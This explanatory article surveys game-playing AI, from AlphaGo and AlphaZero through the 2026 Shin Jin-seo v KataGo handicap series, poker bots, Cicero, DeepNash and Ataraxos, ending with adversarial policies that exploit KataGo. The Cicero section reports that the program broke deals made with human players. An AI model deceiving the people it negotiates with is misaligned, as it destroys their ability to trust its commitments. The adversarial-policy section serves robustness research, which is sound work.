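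That paper covers the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind strengthened it before the match with Lee. Lee had two hours per game and then three one-minute periods, with no handicap. AlphaGo took an unassailable 3–0 lead on 12 March 2016, according to a caption in Morris (2017), *Google’s AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia’s Go Champs*.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which was far from where professionals expected a stone. Its policy network estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in ten thousand, but the search rated the move highly and AlphaGo played it. Lee won the fourth game after finding an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances fell only several moves later, when it was already losing. AlphaGo won the fifth game. A year later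 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### One turn of AlphaZero's training cycle

AlphaZero dropped both the human games and the quick playouts. All of its training data came from its own search, so the search had to choose better moves than the network guiding it would choose alone.

Each time the search passes through a position, it follows the move with the highest value of

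Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, from −1 to +1. P is the probability that the network gave the move before the search. N is the number of times the search has visited moves from this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a move that the network gave a high probability and the search has barely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

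Here is an invented position with three possible moves after 100 visits, with c set to 1.

| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 54 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The network gave A twice the probability it gave B, but B has led to better positions, so the search visits B next. AlphaZero made 800 visits for each move in training. If the averages in the table stayed the same, about 647 of those visits would go to B, 149 to A and 4 to C. Dividing by 800 gives the search's probabilities, roughly 0.81, 0.19 and 0.005. AlphaZero then chooses a move according to these probabilities and repeats the process each turn until the game ends.

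The network now learns from each position to give probabilities closer to the search's. If training raises B from 0.3 to 0.55 and lowers A to 0.4 and C to 0.05, the imitation term in the training formula, −π·log p, falls from 1.08 to 0.67. The network also learns to predict the game's result. A single win is weak evidence about one position in the middle of the game, but over millions of games the network's estimate moves towards the average result of similar positions. The improved network then guides the search in new games, and the cycle repeats.

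A program that learns only from itself can avoid repeating many of its mistakes because the rules supply the true result whenever a game ends. Near the end, the search can reach finished games directly, so the network can learn to judge late positions fairly well. Those judgments then improve the search from slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening. The program must know the rules for this to work, a requirement that DeepMind relaxed in a successor called MuZero.

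However, the result of a game gives a program little information to learn from. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, points out in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a game provides a lot of feedback about individual moves but only one final winner. The part of the network that predicts the winner therefore learns slowly. DeepMind made up for this by using many games. It trained the chess version of AlphaZero for nine hours on 44 million games, which it generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

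### The Stockfish dispute

AlphaZero's unbeaten match against Stockfish was one of three 100-game matches that DeepMind reported in December 2017, all played at one minute per move. AlphaZero also beat the shogi program Elmo, with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned without human games.

Chess programmers objected to how DeepMind had set up Stockfish. Its developers had designed it to spend more time on critical moves, which the fixed minute per move prevented. DeepMind gave it only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions, although it ran on 64 processor threads. The version was a year old and had no library of prepared openings. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on chips suited to neural networks, which Stockfish could not use.

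The critics were right that the original conditions favored AlphaZero, but it also won a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to tournament chess, which DeepMind reported in *Science* a year later. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had far more memory than in the first match. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57.5 percent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo, compared with about 100 in the first match. The longer games may account for some of the difference, since strong engines draw more often when they have more time. AlphaZero also won smaller matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with an opening library.

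### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the Korean media group Hankyung marked the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with a three-game series in Seoul between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and KataGo, a free program that Korean professionals use in training. The Korean news article *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) reports that a match between Shin and AlphaGo was proposed when Hassabis visited Korea that April, but Google opposed it.

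KataGo uses AlphaZero's training cycle with many refinements. Wu says that DeepMind deliberately avoided tricks specific to Go to show how much the plain method could learn, which left him many easy improvements to make. For instance, AlphaZero's network passed information across the board only from point to neighbouring point, layer by layer. Wu added a way to take in the whole board within one layer, because a fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite one. With such changes, KataGo learned Go far more efficiently, partly because Wu gave up some of the generality that DeepMind wanted to demonstrate.

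Lee and Ke had played AlphaGo without a handicap. Shin told the organisers that beating today's programs that way was impossible. He thought three handicap stones would make him the favourite and two would give him a reasonable chance, so they settled on two. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and that the organisers stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns. Shin would earn 50 million won for each game, another 50 million for each win, and a luxury car if he won twice.

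#### What two stones are worth

Black moves first in Go, which is an advantage, so White receives about 7 points of compensation, called *komi*, in an even game. With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White plays. White received only half a point of komi in this series.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in August 2026 that the handicap gives Black one extra move on top of the usual advantage of going first, which is worth about half a move. Each additional stone is worth 12 to 15 points in KataGo's evaluations in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, so one and a half moves should be worth roughly 18 to 22 points. Most reports gave Shin's starting lead as 18.5 points, though the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 put it at about 17.

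The estimates shown during the games gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning with this lead. These estimates come from self-play, so they apply to a player as strong as the engine. Human professionals do much worse from the same start. Morse says that FineArt, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90 percent of its online games against professionals when it gives them two stones.

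#### The three games

KataGo surprised Shin with its first stone of the first game, on 17 July. Morse says Shin took the odd move as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him rather than simply play the best moves. He played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. His estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). Shin resigned after 245 moves.

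For the second game, two days later, Shin planned to use up space on the board so that KataGo would have less room to outplay him. In the lower right corner he played the "flying knife", a long opening sequence that professionals study in detail. It lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, while his estimated chance of winning stayed at 99 percent.

Shin then took a risk at move 160 by cutting off a group of White stones in the centre. This increased his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowered his estimated chance of winning from 99 to 98 percent, because the position had become more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell to 89 percent. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He found the right sequence and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes. KataGo used at most about 48 minutes of that, since it made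 145 moves at up to 20 seconds each.

The last game, on 21 July, had no comparable fight. Shin built up territory, attacked at move 80 and turned the strength he gained in the centre into points. He counted the score repeatedly towards the end and won by 11.5 points, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports from Korean news coverage. He won the series 2–1 and received 250 million won and the car. Korean commentators had said before the series that even one win would be a success.

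#### The headlines

After Shin lost the first game, the Korean news site 이데일리 ran the headline *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), which says that he could not get past AI even with a two-stone handicap. After he won the second, the headline of 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called him the first human to break through KataGo's wall, and the two stones were mentioned in the summary underneath. PC Gamer's English-language headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, also omitted the handicap. The Chinese news site 观察者网 put the handicap in the first words of its headline and added that the match was not on equal terms.

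Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, but Lee Sedol had already won a handicap game against another strong Go program in December 2019, before losing the next (Smith, 2019, *Human vs AI handicap go*). In 2023, an amateur beat KataGo repeatedly without a handicap, though only by exploiting a specific flaw.

#### How large the gap is

Handicap games can measure how much stronger a machine is than a human when the machine wins every game played on equal terms. In that case the Elo formula gives no finite lead, and the results show only that the gap is large. If the human gets a head start of extra stones in Go, both sides can win, and the size of the handicap indicates how far apart they are.

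Shin lost his entire 18.5-point lead in the first game, 14 points of it in the second and 7 in the third. If he had started level and given up points at the same rate, he would have lost all three games. This is only a rough guide, because both sides would have played differently in an even game. Shin gave up some points on purpose in the third game to keep the position simple, which makes no sense for a player without a lead, and KataGo would not have needed to catch up. Morse notes that, with Shin's play in the third game, the result would have been close even without the extra stone if White had received no komi, but he doesn't believe that Shin is that close to KataGo.

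The best human's deficit of 7 to 14 points against KataGo is small on a board with 361 intersections, but it is enough to lose almost every even game, because KataGo rarely gives points back. Morse thinks a perfect player would gain less than 14 points against KataGo over a whole game, perhaps only 7 or 8.

The conditions may also have made the gap look smaller than it is. KataGo has a style of play for handicap games, which Wu trained by giving one copy more search than its opponent. The forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020) explains that both copies always played as well as they could. In an actual game, the network receives a signal that it is the stronger player and then plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may fail to answer. Morse believes the organisers turned some of these features down, although KataGo's strange opening in the first game made him suspect at the time that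 the handicap style was on. The sponsors have talked of repeating the match every year, and next time KataGo may use the handicap style and search during its opponent's turns.

Shin also had the advantage of time. Professionals' poor record against FineArt comes from casual games at one minute per move. A player with their 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time, so Shin's chances in Seoul were probably better than that. He is much stronger than most professionals, had hours to think and a large prize to play for, and faced a different program on restricted settings. Three games are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered. South Korea's Yonhap news agency took the result as proof that human players can still compete with the best AI and keep improving. The result does show that the best human can compete when given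 two stones and five hours, but it can't show improvement because there was no earlier series under the same conditions.

| Match | Time | Head start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 2 hours each for the first 40 moves | None | 3½–2½ to Deep Blue |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | 2 hours each, then one-minute periods | None | 4–1 to AlphaGo |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2017 | 1 minute per move each | None | 64–36 to AlphaZero |
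| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2018 | 3 hours each, plus 15 seconds per move | None | 574½–425½ to AlphaZero |
| KataGo v Shin Jin-seo, 2026 | Shin 5 hours, KataGo 20 seconds per move | Two stones to Shin | 2–1 to Shin |

### What a score can measure

Scores like these are good evidence of playing strength under the stated rules, but not of how a player achieves it. Near the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue made a rook move that nobody could explain. Kasparov's team concluded that the machine must have looked extraordinarily far ahead. Campbell later told the writer Nate Silver that, because of a bug, the program had failed to choose a move and had fallen back on picking one at random.

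Morse thinks that Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games in Seoul, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's opinion, but nobody could confirm or reject it from the scores. Deep Blue, by contrast, won largely by calculating, which is how people usually assume computers win.

Shin also used knowledge that KataGo lacked. He chose the flying knife because he had memorised the right answers, many of them from studying KataGo. The program receives a board position but no information about who is playing or what that person has studied, so it treated the sequence as a difficult fight that a weaker player would probably get wrong. Davis had credited Kasparov with the same kind of thinking in 1996.

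A Go program that wins on one board isn't necessarily as strong on another, even a smaller one. Wu tried to use KataGo to compile a guide to the best openings on a board of 9 by 9 lines, which many people use for shorter games, but it kept changing its evaluations and refuting its own moves. He had to train the network for several more months on 9-by-9 positions before it was good enough, and many of its evaluations there are still doubtful.

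## Matches with hidden information, many players or negotiation

In poker and Stratego, the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces, so good players have to vary their play.

### Why good players bluff at random

Suppose Ann and Bob have one bet left in a hand of poker, with 100 chips in the pot. Ann is equally likely to hold a strong hand that beats Bob's or a weak one that loses to it, and Bob can't tell which. Ann may bet 100 chips. If she does, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in 100 chips of his own to see her cards. She always bets her strong hands, so all she has to decide is how often to bluff with the weak ones. This is how many chips she wins on average:

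| How often Ann bluffs with a weak hand | If Bob always folds | If Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 |

Bob can hold Ann to an average of 50 chips by always folding to her bets if she never bluffs, or by always calling if she always bluffs. If she bluffs with half of her weak hands, she averages 75 whatever he does. One bet in three is then a bluff, so when Bob calls, he loses 100 chips two times out of three and gains 200 the other time, and breaks even on average.

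Ann must choose her bluffs at random, since Bob could exploit any pattern. Bob should also call at random, half the time. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. On average, Ann's bluffs earn nothing, but her strong hands earn 150 chips each because Bob has to call some of her bets in case she is bluffing.

Samuel Sokota, lead author on the Ataraxos paper, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." This makes self-play difficult. If Ann never bluffs, Bob learns to fold. Ann then learns to bluff every time, Bob learns to call, and Ann stops bluffing again. Two copies of a program can repeat this cycle indefinitely without improving.

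Hidden information also makes search harder. A chess engine can analyse an endgame without knowing how the players reached it, but a poker program can't analyse the last round of betting without considering the earlier ones. The hands each player is likely to hold depend on how they would have bet every possible hand in those rounds.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, because the actions of two players can combine to hurt a third, even by accident.

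### Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2017), played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals who specialised in it. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to work through even once. Brown and Sandholm therefore had the program solve a simplified game that had fewer bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical.

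Libratus learned the simplified game through self-play. For each action it kept a running total, called the regret, of how much better that action would have done than its actual mix of choices. It chose actions with high regret more often. Its average strategy over the practice games approached an equilibrium, and the developers called the result the blueprint.

Libratus followed the blueprint in the early betting rounds. From the third round on, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. By the program's estimate, this strategy had to leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, with any hand that mattered. Overnight, Libratus calculated responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that its blueprint lacked. The professionals therefore faced a program that changed during the match, as Kasparov had. Brown and Sandholm argue that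 these additions would work against anyone, because they mostly filled gaps in Libratus's own play and did not target an opponent's habits.

Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 14.7 chips a hand, or about 1.76 million over the match's 120,000 hands. Poker needs long matches because luck dominates any single hand. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent, which implies that one hand's result typically varied by about 14 big blinds, roughly a hundred times the average win. The match took 20 days even though the organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice with the sides swapped, so that one professional held the cards that Libratus held against another.

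Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, played six-player poker in 2019. It also used a blueprint from self-play and improved on it by searching during the game. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program.

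Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against five humans at a time, as Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports. Facebook put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The developers could limit the match to 10,000 hands because they used a statistical correction for luck. If Pluribus received very good cards, the correction subtracted what such cards are normally worth. They estimated that they would otherwise have needed about ten times as many hands. The result was still less certain than Libratus's. The standard error was 25 thousandths of a big blind, and a program no better than its opponents would have done this well about 3 times in 100. Equilibrium theory also does not guarantee that a strategy like Pluribus's will do well with six players, so its results were the only evidence that the strategy was good.

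### Video games: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind and OpenAI moved on to video games, which, as Smithsonian Magazine pointed out, combine strategy with physical dexterity. Dexterity complicates the comparison with human players because a machine can win by acting faster than a person physically can.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches revealed in January 2019. StarCraft players build armies and fight in real time, and can see the enemy only near their own units. AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals, but in battles it produced bursts of fast, precise commands that no human could match. It also took in everything visible on the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use the camera, and one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it in a live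 game. That version had trained for only a week, so its loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

DeepMind described a stronger version in *Nature* that October. It used the camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players with each of the game's three races. These results are better evidence of strategic skill than the 5–0 wins, but they don't show that AlphaStar could beat the best players.

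OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five in which each player controls one character. In August 2018 it lost both games against professional teams at the game's world championship. In April 2019 an improved version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 characters (Chollet counted 16) and left out items that let one player control several units. Choosing and countering characters is a large part of Dota strategy, so the match was a narrower game than the one OG had played to win the championship.

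OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, with the same restrictions. The program won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times, so some teams must have won more than once. Its two wins against the champions had not shown that it could be beaten repeatedly. Finding a program's weaknesses evidently depends on how many people look for them and how often they can try, as well as on how good the players are.

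### Negotiation: Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands a European power before the First World War. Everyone can see the board, but players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. They need allies to make progress, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Cicero, a program from Meta, played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, exchanging written messages with 82 human players. It earned 25.8 percent of the available points on average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Meta said that its score was more than double the human average of 12.4 percent. But that average is what remained for each of the other six players after Cicero took its share. An equal share among seven players is 14.3 percent, and Cicero earned about 1.8 times that.

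Cicero wrote its messages to fit its plans. A model first predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning procedure then looked for better moves for Cicero while staying close to how people actually play, because a program that learns only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that human allies don't understand. This procedure produced intended moves for Cicero and for the person it was writing to, and a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote a message to fit them. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have damaged Cicero's position. Cicero repeated the process when it received a reply.

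Cicero's messages usually matched its plans at the time of writing, so Meta called it largely honest. But it could change its plans afterwards, and Peter Park and colleagues later documented games in which it broke deals it had made.

Negotiation seems closer to general intelligence than playing Go, since it involves language and other people's motives, but a Diplomacy player can also win by choosing better moves. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate negotiation from strategy by running about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed the humans on strategy but was poor at persuading them and at handling deception. Its wins are therefore weaker evidence of negotiating skill than the game's name suggests.

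### Stratego: DeepNash

Stratego combines poker's bluffing with the length of a board game. It has 10⁵³⁵ possible states, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for Texas hold'em (Physics Today, *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, 2022). Poker methods fail partly because a Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves, according to DeepMind (2022), which developed the Stratego program DeepNash. Playing without searching ahead, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, an online gaming site, and reached the site's top three.

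The headline's word "solve" overstated the result, and Sokota and colleagues give reasons to doubt that DeepNash had even reached the level of the best humans. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the mistakes that programs make. They also did not know that its strategy never changed, which meant they could safely repeat a trick that had worked. At the 2023 world championship, where visitors knew what they were playing, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Most of the top-ranked players who played it won, including Pim Niemeijer.

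### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Sokota and his colleagues, mostly university researchers, published their Stratego program Ataraxos in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. The program has two neural networks that learn through self-play. A setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time. A move network gives a probability for each legal move and predicts the game's result, as AlphaZero's network does. The move network plays games that start from the setup network's arrangements, and the results train both networks.

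To stop the networks from going in circles as Ann and Bob did, the developers pulled them towards random play during training and limited how much they could change at each step. The pull was strong and the steps were large at first, then both shrank together. For Ann, the pull would keep her away from the extremes of never and always bluffing, and the smaller steps would keep her from overshooting as the pull weakened. When the developers reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then settled into predictable habits that opponents could exploit. The program stayed weak when they reduced it too slowly.

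Apart from this, Ataraxos uses fairly standard training methods called policy gradients, which raise the probability of moves that led to better results than expected. According to MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly do better when information is hidden, but a study co-authored by Sokota challenged this assumption.

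Ataraxos learned from 163 million games. Its training used 16 high-end processors for a week, then four of them for another four days to train the network that guesses concealed pieces. This would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training, which used about 5.5 billion games, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices. Part of the saving came from a very fast simulator, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game. One method was to train only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the developers' surprise, also made the program stronger.

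### How Ataraxos chooses a move

AlphaZero can begin its search from the position on the board, but Ataraxos must first guess what most of the opponent's pieces are, because they are concealed.

The guesses come from a belief network, which the developers trained on games between copies of the finished program. The simulator held the identity of every piece in those games, so the network could learn which patterns of movement tend to indicate which pieces. During a match, the network fills in the concealed pieces one at a time, taking into account the ones already filled in. Repeating this produces many different complete boards, with the more likely ones appearing more often.

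The program then tries each promising move on these boards. The move network plays both sides for up to 40 turns and predicts who will win from there. The program averages these predictions to get a value for the move.

Ataraxos does not simply play the move with the highest value. It makes one more training step, for this decision only, which shifts probability towards the better moves. In slightly simplified form, it multiplies the network's probability for each move by e^(value/0.02), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an invented example:

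| Move | Network's probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Move B looks slightly better than move A, so its probability nearly doubles, but the program chooses between them at random and still plays A 42 percent of the time. Even an opponent who knew the whole procedure couldn't be sure which move was coming or what to infer from it about the piece.

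The number 0.02 controls how closely the program stays to the network's original choices. In tests by Sokota and colleagues, the move network alone had an Elo rating of 2095, and adding the search raised it to 2218. When they removed the restraint, so that the program nearly always chose the move with the highest value, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network alone. The values are based on an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so a program that relies on them completely does badly against anyone who plays differently. Replacing the learned guesses about the pieces with guesses from a model of a player who moves at random lowered the rating less, to 2148, although the margins of error are wide enough that the exact difference is uncertain.

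### The match with Niemeijer

Niemeijer and Ataraxos played their 20 games on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus three free seconds for every move. Ataraxos took about 1.26 seconds per move. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, which is 85 percent of the points.

Strong Stratego players rarely beat each other by much, because everyone has to take risks with incomplete information. Unlike Gravon's players, Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, which Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered a large handicap for Ataraxos. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* includes recordings of every game, so other players can look for chances that he missed.

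People who faced Ataraxos said its pieces were hard to read. It placed its Flag, the piece a player must not lose, in back corners that humans think are difficult to defend. It avoided some common bluffs and tried others that people consider too risky. When behind, it stalled and pestered in ways that some players find rude. It also seemed uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place. A player who guesses concealed pieces well and bluffs at the right rate would give that impression.

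Ataraxos bluffed successfully against Niemeijer with no record of his earlier games and without adjusting to him during the series. As in Ann's case, it only needed to bluff at about the right frequency. Bluffing looks like a psychological skill, and DeepMind wrote in 2022 that Stratego requires a "human-like capacity" for playing a poor hand well. Someone who expected bluffing to require insight into other people has reason to conclude from this match that it does not, much as Hofstadter concluded from Deep Blue that chess did not require thought.

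Zewe suggests that systems like Ataraxos could one day help with business negotiations, cybersecurity or military decisions. Sokota and colleagues say this depends on someone being able to build a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. A Stratego simulator can update millions of positions a second, but nobody has one like that for a business negotiation, where the possible moves are open-ended and the parties may not know what they want. Ataraxos has made hidden information much less of an obstacle, but it can still learn only tasks that it can practise millions of times.

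### What the scores can establish

The p-value shows how much evidence each match provides that the winner was really better. It is the probability that the winner would have done at least as well if the two players were equally good, each with a 50 percent chance of winning any game that isn't drawn.

Ataraxos and Niemeijer had 16 decisive games, which could have turned out in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, equally likely ways. In 16 of those ways Ataraxos loses exactly one game, and in one way it loses none. The p-value is therefore 17/65,536, or about 0.00026. The same method gives these results for other matches:

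| Match | Decisive games | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos v Niemeijer, 2025 | 15–1 | 17/65,536 | 0.00026 |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 6/32 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI Five v OG, 2019 | 2–0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 | 4/8 | 0.5 |

The most famous matches provide the weakest statistical evidence. If Deep Blue had been only as good as Kasparov, it would still have won at least two of the three decisive games half the time. Equal players would also produce a result like AlphaGo's 4–1 win fairly often. People are confident that programs surpassed humans at chess and Go because of the many later games, since the 1997 and 2016 matches alone could not have settled the matter.

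A small p-value doesn't measure how much better the winner is. On the same assumptions, 15 wins in 16 decisive games are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent. The low end corresponds to an Elo lead of about 150 points, which would make the winner clearly stronger but far from unbeatable.

Sokota and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind their p-value don't hold, because the games were not independent. Niemeijer could learn from one game and change his approach in the next, so his chance of winning was not the same throughout. Dependent results can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. If a player tried each plan for four games, and the plan decided all four, sixteen straight losses would amount to only four independent results. An equal player would then lose all sixteen with probability 1/16, not 1/65,536.

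The dependence between games probably made Ataraxos's task harder in this match, since only Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next. If he had found a reliable weakness in the fifth game, he could have used it in the next fifteen. He may also have lost a few games by experimenting, although the bonus for each win and draw gave him a reason not to. One series of 20 games isn't enough to measure these effects.

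Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship. The opponents presumably varied in strength, but they brought many different styles of play, and no single opponent could affect all the results by learning how Ataraxos played.

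## Tests that look for a champion program's weaknesses

A match shows how often a program beats people who are trying to play well, but it may not reveal weaknesses that good play rarely exposes, as OpenAI Five's public losses suggested. Researchers can also test a program by training an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent, called an adversarial policy, only has to exploit one program's weaknesses and may otherwise be bad at the game.

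The best-known target is KataGo, the Go program that Shin Jin-seo beat in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a 2022 version. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it was far stronger than any human and because self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, should already expose weaknesses. If one copy finds a flaw in the other's play, it wins games until training corrects the flaw. In idealised versions of self-play, the program provably approaches an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

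### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned through much the same cycle of search and training as KataGo, but it played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the network's parameters.

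An adversary that begins with random moves would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weaker versions. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, using a trick that is close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left some hopeless stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had won, and the adversary passed too. Human players would normally remove the hopeless stones before counting, but the computer rules KataGo trained under leave them on the board, where they kept the area from counting as KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a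 win by about 135 points on average when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a flaw unrelated to scoring. They estimated that its training used 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by a group with several of the same members, puts the share at 10 percent, using a higher estimate of KataGo's computation.

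The new adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Without search, KataGo is only about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players, so this result isn't a win over superhuman play. With 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 95.7 percent of 1,052 games. With ten million steps, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour per move, it lost 72 percent of only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

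### The ring that KataGo misjudges

A Go player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent has to capture the whole group at once. Beginners therefore learn early to check how many empty points a group has left.

Most groups branch like a tree. Occasionally a group joins up with itself to form a ring around some of the opponent's stones. KataGo often treats such a ring as safe even when the opponent has almost surrounded it from the outside.

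Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked hopeless, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and its huge lead with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

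To check that the ring shape itself was responsible, the researchers changed the colour of one or two stones to break the ring in a position. They chose changes that did not affect the best move, the safety of any group or which player was ahead. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

In an edited podcast interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. Human players have one for "eyes", the enclosed empty points that a surrounded group needs to survive. If the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to an eye, players usually treat the eye as worthless. That rule can fail for a group that forms a ring. Rings are also very rare in self-play, so a network gets little practice at judging them.

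Searching further ahead helped KataGo but did not make it safe from the adversary. With 500,000 search steps, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. But the fully trained adversary set traps that took more moves to spring. In five positions from that version's wins, each taken at KataGo's last chance to save the game, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion search steps.

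### Why no single ranking fits

The adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary therefore beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

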